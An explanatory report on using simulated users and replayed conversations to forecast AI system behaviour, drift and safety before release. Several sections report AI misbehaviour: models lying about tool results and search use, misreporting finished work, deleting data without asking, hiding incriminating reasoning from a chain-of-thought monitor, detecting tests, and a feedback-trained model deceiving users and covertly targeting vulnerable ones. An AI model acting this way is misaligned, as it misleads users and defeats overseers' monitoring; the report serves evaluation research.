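| Score | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, punctuation, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How much detail the customer gives, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
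| Clarification | Doubts, questions and pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | How often the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the conversation | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Each of the first four scores is an average of smaller comparisons. A comparison's score is 100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H), where M is the simulator's figure for some behaviour and H is the human figure. People used a polite word such as "please" in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o did in 49.0%, which gives 100 × 2 × 15.3/64.3, or 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives 7.

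To score task outcomes, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and find the gap at each level between the agent's success with people and its success with the simulator. The score is 100 minus the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. The score for ratings is 100 minus the average difference between the simulator's survey answers and people's, as a percentage of each scale.

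Simulated customers gave more information at once than human participants, stayed polite and complained less. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only those and later couldn't say which order they meant. GPT-4o, simulating a customer on the same task, answered in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

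A more capable model does not necessarily simulate customers better. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 on the index, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. This result gives little reason to assume that the current leading models, which are newer than those in the study, would do better. Zhou and colleagues also tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by telling it, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt twice as often as people did, and its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

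The human participants also differed from real customers, because they were following instructions and had no money at stake. A customer who has really lost a refund may be angrier than any of them, in which case the true gap is larger than the one measured.

### Which people, and how varied

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran the retail part of τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tested last year's agent with one customer model and this year's with another could mistake a difference caused by the customer models for an improvement in the agent.

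The researchers also recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent succeeded half the time with simulated customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged over the difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, simulated success rates matched real ones equally poorly for Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English.

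Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation makes the hardest tasks look too hard, but this finding is less certain. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five about a third of the time by chance, so we should expect some improvement with human customers. The difference between the two groups of Americans is more robust, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results.

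Conversations with simulated customers can also fail for different reasons than those with real customers. In 45 failed conversations of each kind, the researchers blamed the customer alone for 62% of failures with real customers and 40% with simulated ones. An engineer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on misunderstandings.

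Matching individuals is harder still. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's chat assistant, and built a simulated twin of each person. The twins matched the people well on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9 (1 is perfect), though this may overstate the match, since a twin that always bought something would score the same if 82% of the people did. Only about 2% of the twins chose the same product as their human counterparts. This matters for testing a recommender that learns from purchases, because it learns from which products people choose.

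An index based on averages can miss a lack of variety. For example, 15% of messages could be polite because every customer is occasionally polite or because a few customers always are. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews in which simulated people converge on an "average persona" and usually vary less than real populations.

If simulated users vary less than real ones, a safety test could miss the users it is meant to find. Suppose real viewers of a video app watch for an average of 90 minutes a night, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, and simulated viewers have the same average but half the standard deviation. If both follow a bell curve, about 23,000 in a million real viewers watch for more than two and a half hours, but only about 30 in a million simulated ones do.

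### A trait that leaks

The persona is supposed to let a tester change one feature of a user without changing the rest. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, tested this for activity, a trait that should determine only how long a user keeps browsing. They switched low-activity users to high activity and kept their tastes the same. Each user saw 20 items, best first, over up to five pages. The table shows how satisfied Agent4Rec's users were with lists of films, scored out of ten.

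| Share of the list that suits the user | Low activity | High activity |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3.18 | 7.44 |
| One quarter | 3.15 | 6.99 |
| One tenth | 3.06 | 6.51 |

Making the simulated users more active raised their satisfaction by at least 3.4 points, while making the recommendations much worse lowered it by less than one point. The less active users' scores were low and barely changed, partly because these users left after the first page and saw little of the decline. But the active users saw several pages, watched more films that didn't match their tastes, and still reported being fairly satisfied. A developer comparing two recommenders could get a higher score just by simulating more active users.

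Kim and colleagues contrast this with real data, in which more active users give lower ratings on average. That comparison is only suggestive, because it is between different people and doesn't show how one person's standards change when they start watching more.

The leak is especially problematic in a long simulation. Suppose a tester raises the sleepless viewer's activity each month to represent a growing habit. The viewer's reported satisfaction would tend to rise too, even as the clips became less suitable, so the forecast would show a satisfied user.

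To reduce the excess browsing, Kim and colleagues calculate from each person's history how much of a typical session falls into that person's favourite categories. The program labels every page by this standard, and the simulated user must leave after two poor pages in a row. This reduced the browsing, but it also brings back a hand-written rule for behaviour, with thresholds that the researchers set separately for films and CDs.

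### The case for using them anyway

The best argument for using language models as simulated users is that they can produce open-ended language. RecSim's simulated viewers can choose from a list, but they can't ask a chat assistant a follow-up question, misread its answer or change the subject. To test a new assistant in a closed loop without real users, a developer needs a simulator that can write the user's side of the conversation.

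Language models are also fast, and they cost less than recruiting people. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) gives an example in which 100 agents each make ten decisions at each of 100 steps. With 100 tokens (short pieces of text) in and 100 out per call, the 100,000 calls would have cost about $5 at the lowest OpenAI price in June 2025, which is less than paying one participant for an afternoon. Prompts that contain a long history cost far more, and an equation-based simulation costs almost nothing.

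Simulated users also make tests repeatable. Yang and colleagues could start four recommenders with the same shoppers and the same histories, which no live experiment can do. However, a developer who wants to repeat a test next year needs a model that will still be available. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, but its maker had retired it. Running Qwen3-8B on their own machines, as Yang and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

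Errors in how simulated users behave can cancel out when a developer compares two versions of a system, as they may have done in the Shopify tests. But overly cooperative simulated users can help one version more than the other. Suppose agent A resolves 80% of cases when the customer gives every detail at once and 50% otherwise, while agent B, which asks more questions, resolves 72% and 65%. If 90% of simulated customers give every detail at once but only 40% of real customers do, A will resolve more cases in the simulation (77% to 71%) and B will resolve more in deployment (68% to 62%).

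The evidence behind many of these simulations is weaker than their realism suggests. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact with one another, and 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the behaviour seemed believable. They ask for evidence that is about the mechanism under study, comes from human data or preregistered experiments, and holds over several runs. They argue that realistic prose is poor evidence that a simulation can show how an algorithm affects what people share.

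They also warn that language models have been trained on the published research, so a simulated society that forms echo chambers may be repeating its findings. RecLoop is less exposed to this problem than a simulated social network, because its shoppers only pick products and the narrowing appears in the recommender's lists. It still lacks the human data and the repeated runs.

### From one session to six months

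Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study role-played one service request at a time. Those in Seshadri and colleagues' study did four requests in about 40 minutes, and those in Sun and colleagues' study did two shopping tasks. These studies therefore test the choice model but not the transition model.

A language-model user changes over time through memory and reflection, and nobody sets the speed of that change directly. RecLoop's anchor probably pulls shoppers back towards their original tastes, as a value of *a* below 1 did in the earlier section's monthly loop. The strength of this pull depends on the wording of the prompt, the model, and the choice to reflect every five cycles. The modeller had to write down a rate of 3% or 1% in the chocolate-and-kale example, but here the rate isn't written down anywhere, and a new version of the language model could change it without anyone noticing.

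A developer can measure how quickly simulated users' choices shift by giving them a fixed feed and recording what they choose. Finding a human rate to compare this with is harder. Google's experiments on how people learn to ignore advertisements provide one, but a language model may have been trained on descriptions of them. Reproducing the published effect would therefore be weaker evidence that the model behaves like human users than the same result from a simulator built from equations.

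A better test would follow the same people for months. The researchers would build each person's twin from the first week's records, give both the same versions of the service, and compare how far the two populations had moved and how widely they had spread. As with the 3% and 1% rates, a good match in the early weeks would be weak evidence about the final result.

### When tester and tested are alike

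Running an AI agent and its simulated customer on the same or similar models doesn't necessarily make the test easier. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o succeeded 67.8% of the time when GPT-4o also played the customer, which was near the bottom of the range. That pairing's results varied least between runs, and the researchers suggest that similar models may give more stable results, but three runs per model are weak evidence.

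The greater danger is an error that neither the assistant nor the simulated user detects. Suppose an assistant writes "your refund has been submitted" when the customer still has to confirm it by email. A simulated customer may accept this and end the conversation, while a real customer calls two weeks later to ask where the money is.

In Zhou and colleagues' survey, GPT-5.1 rated how human the GPT-5.2 agent seemed 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three steps. Other models also generally gave ratings that were too high, so switching to a different company's model would not have solved the problem. The error could accumulate in a closed loop. If a developer retrained an assistant on the approval of simulated users that don't mark down robotic prose, each round could make the prose more robotic, and the scores would keep rising.

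Models can also influence the checks. Kim and colleagues ran their simulated users on GPT-4o-mini and had GPT-4o judge whether the remedy made them more human-like, a circularity that Larooij and Törnberg criticise. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen their human conversations for good role-playing. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject blunt or careless customers, the remaining people would look more like language models than real customers do.

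As with Singh's robot predictors, agreement among simulators means little if they share their mistakes. If three simulators each miss a fault 30% of the time, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if they always miss it together. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds. For questions that don't need language, such as how often a viewer returns, a developer can also simulate users with equations. These simulated users make mistakes for different reasons than a language model does, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence than agreement between two language models.

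## What can replaying real conversations forecast before release?

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can test a new model on records of what real users wrote, so it doesn't need a language model to play them. OpenAI uses such records to estimate how often an unreleased model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and scores its forecasts against real use. The method, called Deployment Simulation, is a form of replay, so it can't reproduce a feedback loop, but its errors show how much inputs changed between one model and the next.

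### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

Suppose a ChatGPT user asked for the cheapest train to Leeds, got an answer, and then asked whether the train runs on Sundays. The method has five steps.

1. The researchers pick a user message at random from recent conversations, here the question about Sundays. They keep everything up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
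3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, labels the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

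In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, step 4 measures decoupled risk, because the old model's deployment produced the conversations. Step 5 measures performative risk.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and the rest with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for either.

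The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of misalignment, such as lying about the results of a web search. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they preregistered their forecasts and tests, meaning they filed them publicly in advance. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the outcomes.

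### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's existing method tests each new model on "challenging prompts" that made earlier models misbehave. If the new model fails more of them than its predecessor, the method predicts more misbehaviour in real use. The method covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts correctly predicted seven. Only four of the 13 changes were part of the GPT-5.4 forecast.

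Of the 14 smaller changes, replay predicted eight correctly and the challenging prompts nine, so neither did much better than a coin toss. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses on large changes occurred because no model failed any of the prompts about extremism, which made it impossible for the method to predict a change.

Replay also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would give a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The error varies widely between behaviours, as these GPT-5.4 results show (rates are per 100,000 replies).

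| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reasoned are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21. A developer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected the behaviour to nearly disappear, but it tripled. Lying about tools also tripled, and the forecast for it was almost exactly right. No simple extrapolation from GPT-5.2 would have predicted that increase.

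### Against a forecast of no change

A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For the published GPT-5.4 rates, this assumption is off by a median factor of about 1.5 too, and by a factor of about five at most.

The preregistered test compared the two approaches with a penalty for each behaviour:

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate, q is the observed rate and ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is smallest when p equals q. For calculator hacking, it is 0.0039 under the replay forecast and 0.0033 under the assumption of no change. Replay had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The difference in averages had a p-value of 0.66, so the test gave no evidence that replay is more accurate overall.

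The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours because the penalty gives more weight to errors in high rates. Replay's loss on false facts almost cancelled its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference between the two approaches. If replay had reproduced calculator hacking more faithfully, they would have scored nearly the same.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay was closer than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours replay, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor for all 11. Replay was closer for three of the other nine behaviours, and a developer doesn't know in advance which group a behaviour will fall into.

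Replay did better against rates estimated from the challenging prompts, coming closer to the actual rates for six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). The result was stronger (p = 0.006) before the researchers corrected an error in those estimates. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes and no longer treat the result as confirmatory. The estimates were also fairly easy to beat, because they relied on a line fitted to just three earlier models for each kind of content.

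Later forecasts have added little to this record. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5 before releasing it. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (the developer's published account of the model's safety tests), OpenAI writes that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the replay software. All the published scores also come from OpenAI itself. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week outside review, agreed in November 2026, of the company's internal alignment evaluations.

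### Wrong environment or changed inputs

A replay forecast can be wrong because the test environment (the software that runs the model and its tools) differs from the real product. It can also be wrong because users send the new model different requests. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. An example with invented rates shows how the comparison works:

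| Measurement | Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|
| New model replayed on the old model's conversations (the forecast) | 30 |
| New model replayed on its own conversations | 20 |
| New model in real use | 40 |

The top two rows have the same model and software, so the factor of 1.5 between them comes from the inputs. The bottom two rows have the same mix of inputs, so the factor of 2 between them comes from the environment. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of only 1.33.

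For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. In a perfectly faithful environment, the bottom two rows would be equal and only the input error would remain. The largest input error for any of the 20 behaviours was a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed this.

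Better software can't remove the other part, however, and only six of the 20 behaviours changed by as much as 2.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For at least one behaviour, then, the change in what users sent mattered about as much as a typical large difference between the models.

### Effects that replay leaves out

The input error measures all changes in what users sent, including those that the new model didn't cause. The GPT-5.2 conversations run from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the Christmas holidays, while the GPT-5.4 conversations come from two weeks in March. Students going back to class would have changed the mix of requests even if OpenAI had released nothing. Williams and colleagues found that the rates for a single model varied over time, typically by more than they differed between successive models. OpenAI adjusted its standing instructions to the models during those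 periods, which may explain some of the variation.

The published comparison can't isolate the new model's effect on users' requests. To do that, OpenAI could keep a random group of users on the old model, then replay the new model on conversations from both groups in the same weeks. Any difference between the groups' results beyond chance would come from how the two models had affected what users asked for.

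It also covers only the second and third weeks after release, too early for most habits to form. Of the 20 behaviours, encouraging emotional reliance is the closest to a slow feedback effect, and its real rate was three times the forecast. Changed inputs can't explain all of that gap, because their largest effect was a factor of 2.5. Even if they explained most of it, the higher rate wouldn't show that users had become more dependent, because the graders label what the model writes.

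The forecast covers only one reply. Suppose the new model tells someone with a headache to describe any new symptom straight away. A grader can judge that reply, but replay can't show whether the person comes back every night with another symptom. OpenAI reports that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. That is a reason to skip the extra turns when the goal is to count misbehaviour per reply, but those forecasts didn't cover how users change over months.

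GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out about three months apart and misbehaved at similar rates in many categories. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in model capabilities. People are also most likely to start using a model differently after such a jump.

### Rare and unfamiliar behaviour

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, but this can't help if the failure depends on a new feature that wasn't available in the old conversations.

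The audit for unfamiliar misbehaviour has one success so far. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that auditing a simulated deployment would have revealed it before release. The behaviour was relatively common, so this is limited evidence about whether an audit would reveal subtler misbehaviour.

An audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The researchers had calculated that the audit should catch any new misbehaviour that occurred more than about 2.9 times in 100,000 conversations. At that rate, they would expect 20 cases, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. But the calculation assumes that the audit notices every behaviour with at least ten cases, and the only positive evidence for this is calculator hacking.

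### Conversations from 2023

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations gave an average error factor of 2.44 for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, where guessing would give 50%. For ordinary chat, inputs two or three years out of date did surprisingly well.

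The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents (models that carry out longer tasks with tools), including lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. The post reports errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other behaviours. It also gives an average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, so the two figures must come from different calculations. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but a gap is to be expected, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and few people in 2023 were giving a chatbot long tasks to complete with tools. A developer replaying today's conversations with a much more capable model would face the same problem.

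Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average WildChat error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Whether the model recognises the test

Replay's clearest advantage is that it looks like real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

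Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9–100% of records from ordinary evaluations. It often identified ordinary evaluations by their exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabeled as tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

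The researchers also searched the chain of thought for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62–76% of records from the two groups of alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

In a forecast for a new model, an older model has written the earlier replies, and the new model might detect that they don't sound like its own. This experiment doesn't test for that because GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations.

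### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a coding agent's conversations is harder because its actions depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could also delete something important during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. When the agent asks to run a command, the simulator writes the output the command would probably have produced.

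The simulator can draw on four sources:

- the original conversation, including the tool results that the old agent received
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands safely
- a database of earlier tool requests and their results
- read-only access to network services

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed GPT-5.4 the real ending of a task beside a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra sources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would be no better than guessing. The researchers had improved both the simulator and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, so a different judge might find flaws that this one missed. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, with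 that newer model as the judge, it picked the simulated version 42% of the time.

OpenAI's replay for GPT-5.6 Sol predicted more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, than under GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' real use then found increases of similar size. This match is encouraging, but some of the replayed tasks came from employees already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the inputs were closer to real deployment than they would be in a forecast made entirely from the old model's records.

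OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor that assigns these flags relies on the agent's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information there, so some of the drop may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This probably does not explain the whole drop, because Astra also caused far fewer harmful outcomes in simulated office work (3.4% of cases against 18.8%, without the usual instructions to ask for confirmation). OpenAI treats the replay result as one more signal about risk inside the company and not as a direct measure of safety for outside users, whose requests differ from those of its own engineers.

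## Can simulation anticipate drift in general-purpose assistants and agents?

Replay stops after one reply, so a developer who wants to know how an assistant will change over a year of use and retraining needs a closed loop. Researchers have simulated several such loops, one at a time. Their results show how an assistant could drift, and sometimes which of two designs would drift less, but not how fast any assistant in service will change. Four loops could cause drift in a general-purpose system:

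- *Approval.* The developer trains the model on users' reactions, and the new model changes what users react to.
- *Recycled text.* The model's output ends up in the training data of later models.
- *Shared beliefs.* Users pick up views from the model, and later models learn views from users.
- *Agents' inputs.* Agents act on their own earlier notes and on one another's work.

The approval and belief loops involve people, so testing them requires simulated users, which imitate real users imperfectly. Simulations of the other two loops are more credible because they can largely use real models.

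### Training on users' reactions

As in the first section's coin example, a model can improve its score by changing what it predicts. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied what leads a learning program to change its users. In one of their tests, the program plays a game against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
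|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point but lowers the next round's by one point. A program that always defects averages −½ per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the program to maximise only the current reward, so it should defect, and with a simple training method it almost always did.

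They then added population-based training, a method that trains many copies at once and regularly overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, because copies that had happened to cooperate a round earlier scored better and survived. The researchers had kept the reward the same and changed only how they selected among copies.

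Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a toy simulation of a news recommender, where readers grow more interested in whatever tops the list and visit more often when they like what they see. Selecting among copies of the recommender increased its accuracy and made readers' interests drift faster and further. At equal accuracy, selection caused more drift than ordinary training only when accuracy exceeded 60%, and caused less drift below that. A test on a weak model could therefore have given false reassurance about a stronger one.

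The readers drift because the researchers wrote rules that make them drift, so the experiment shows only what selection adds to that drift. But an assistant's developer makes a similar selection if they test several versions on users for a month and keep the one with the best ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chat model directly on approval. Their loop has three steps:

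1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, replies to simulated users who want, for example, to book a flight or to talk about a temptation to take drugs.
2. A language model playing the user rates the reply, and the researchers turn the ratings into thumbs up or thumbs down.
3. The researchers train the model on these labels, and the next round starts with the new model.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to mark down replies that mentioned it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model being trained stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of their trips.

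In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers also tried a population in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no worse than before training. Reading transcripts could also have missed the problem, because a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of these users.

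Only the model drifts in this simulation, because the users start fresh in every conversation and cannot become more dependent on its encouragement. The conversations last only one or two turns, because training on up to ten turns proved unstable. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated all their users, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies.

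### What OpenAI's tests missed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people and also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

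Fixed-data tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

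Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed that training on approval can produce sycophancy that standard tests may not detect. That was a good reason to test for sycophancy before adding the new reward. But their simulation didn't predict how strong the effect would be in GPT-4o or include the other changes that OpenAI blames.

Finding this failure also didn't require a long simulation. OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of the full release, so a direct test for flattery might have been enough. A slower version of the loop would be harder to catch. If each update were only slightly more agreeable than the last, A/B tests between consecutive versions might never show a worrying difference, even as the total change became large.

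### Training on the output of earlier models

A model can get worse when it learns from text that earlier models wrote, a problem called model collapse. To simulate it, a researcher trains a model, has it generate data, trains the next model on those data and repeats. The outcome depends mainly on whether the old data are kept. For simple linear models, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proves that the error stays below a fairly small constant if each generation's data are added to all the earlier data. If new data replace the old, the error grows without limit.

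An invented example shows why. Suppose people's messages average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 50. The first model estimates the average from 100 of these messages, then writes messages with that estimated average and the same standard deviation. The next model learns from those. The table shows the typical error in the estimated average, in words.

| What each later model learns from | 1st model | 10th model | 100th model |
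|---|---|---|---|
| 100 messages from the previous model | 5.0 | 15.8 | 50.0 |
| 99 messages from the previous model and one new human message | 5.0 | 15.1 | 33.0 |
| Only the previous model's messages, but 100 more of them each time | 5.0 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| All messages so far, human and generated | 5.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 |

When each new batch of messages replaces the last, each model adds a new sampling error to the one it inherits, so the typical error keeps growing. Generating ever more synthetic data slows this growth but doesn't stop it. When all messages stay in the pool, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its error has less effect, and the typical error never exceeds 6.5 words.

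*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data makes a difference. It does in this example, where the error levels off, but only at about 35 words, seven times its starting value. Each model keeps 99% of the previous model's error, as in the earlier section's monthly loop with *a* = 0.99.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that full replacement is unrealistic, because existing text remains available after a model is trained. More realistically, human and generated text both accumulate, and developers train on a sample of the total. In experiments with this setup, the error appeared to stabilise, but there was no proof of this as of 2025.

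The advice to keep the old data is unusually robust for this field because it doesn't depend on guesses about human behaviour. A forecast for a particular assistant would need guesses about, for example, how much new text comes from models and how heavily people edit it before publishing it. The example also assumes that human messages stay the same. If people start to write like the assistant, newly collected human text will reflect the model's influence too.

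### Users and models that learn from each other

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied this influence on beliefs in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users estimate the same unknown number, and each user keeps taking noisy measurements of it. The AI combines the users' beliefs and announces the result, which the users combine with their own evidence. The AI weights each user's stated confidence by λ₁, and each user weights the AI's by λ₂. A weight of 1 takes the stated confidence at face value, and a weight of 0.1 counts it for a tenth. The users don't realise that the AI learned from them, so they count their own evidence again when the AI repeats it back to them.

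Qiu and colleagues prove that the group finds the right answer if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and becomes confident in a wrong one if the product is greater than 1. Each trip from the AI to the users and back multiplies confidence by this product. At 1.1, a piece of old evidence counts 117 times as much after 50 round trips. New measurements arrive at a steady rate and can't offset this growth, so the random errors in the earliest measurements determine what everyone ends up believing.

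With 100 users, lock-in occurs if both weights exceed 0.1, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. It is weak only if λ₁ stays the same as the number of users grows. If the AI instead divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, the product is λ₂, so lock-in requires λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that people treat the AI as more reliable than it says it is. Someone would have to measure both weights before applying the formula to a real assistant.

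The team also ran a simulation with a language model. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions on a question such as whether population decline is good for the young. It also played an authority that read all their opinions and announced a summary, after which the simulated people updated their views. In the example the paper shows in detail, opinions started divided, and after 200 rounds nearly all had clustered near one extreme. Opinions on all four topics converged at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

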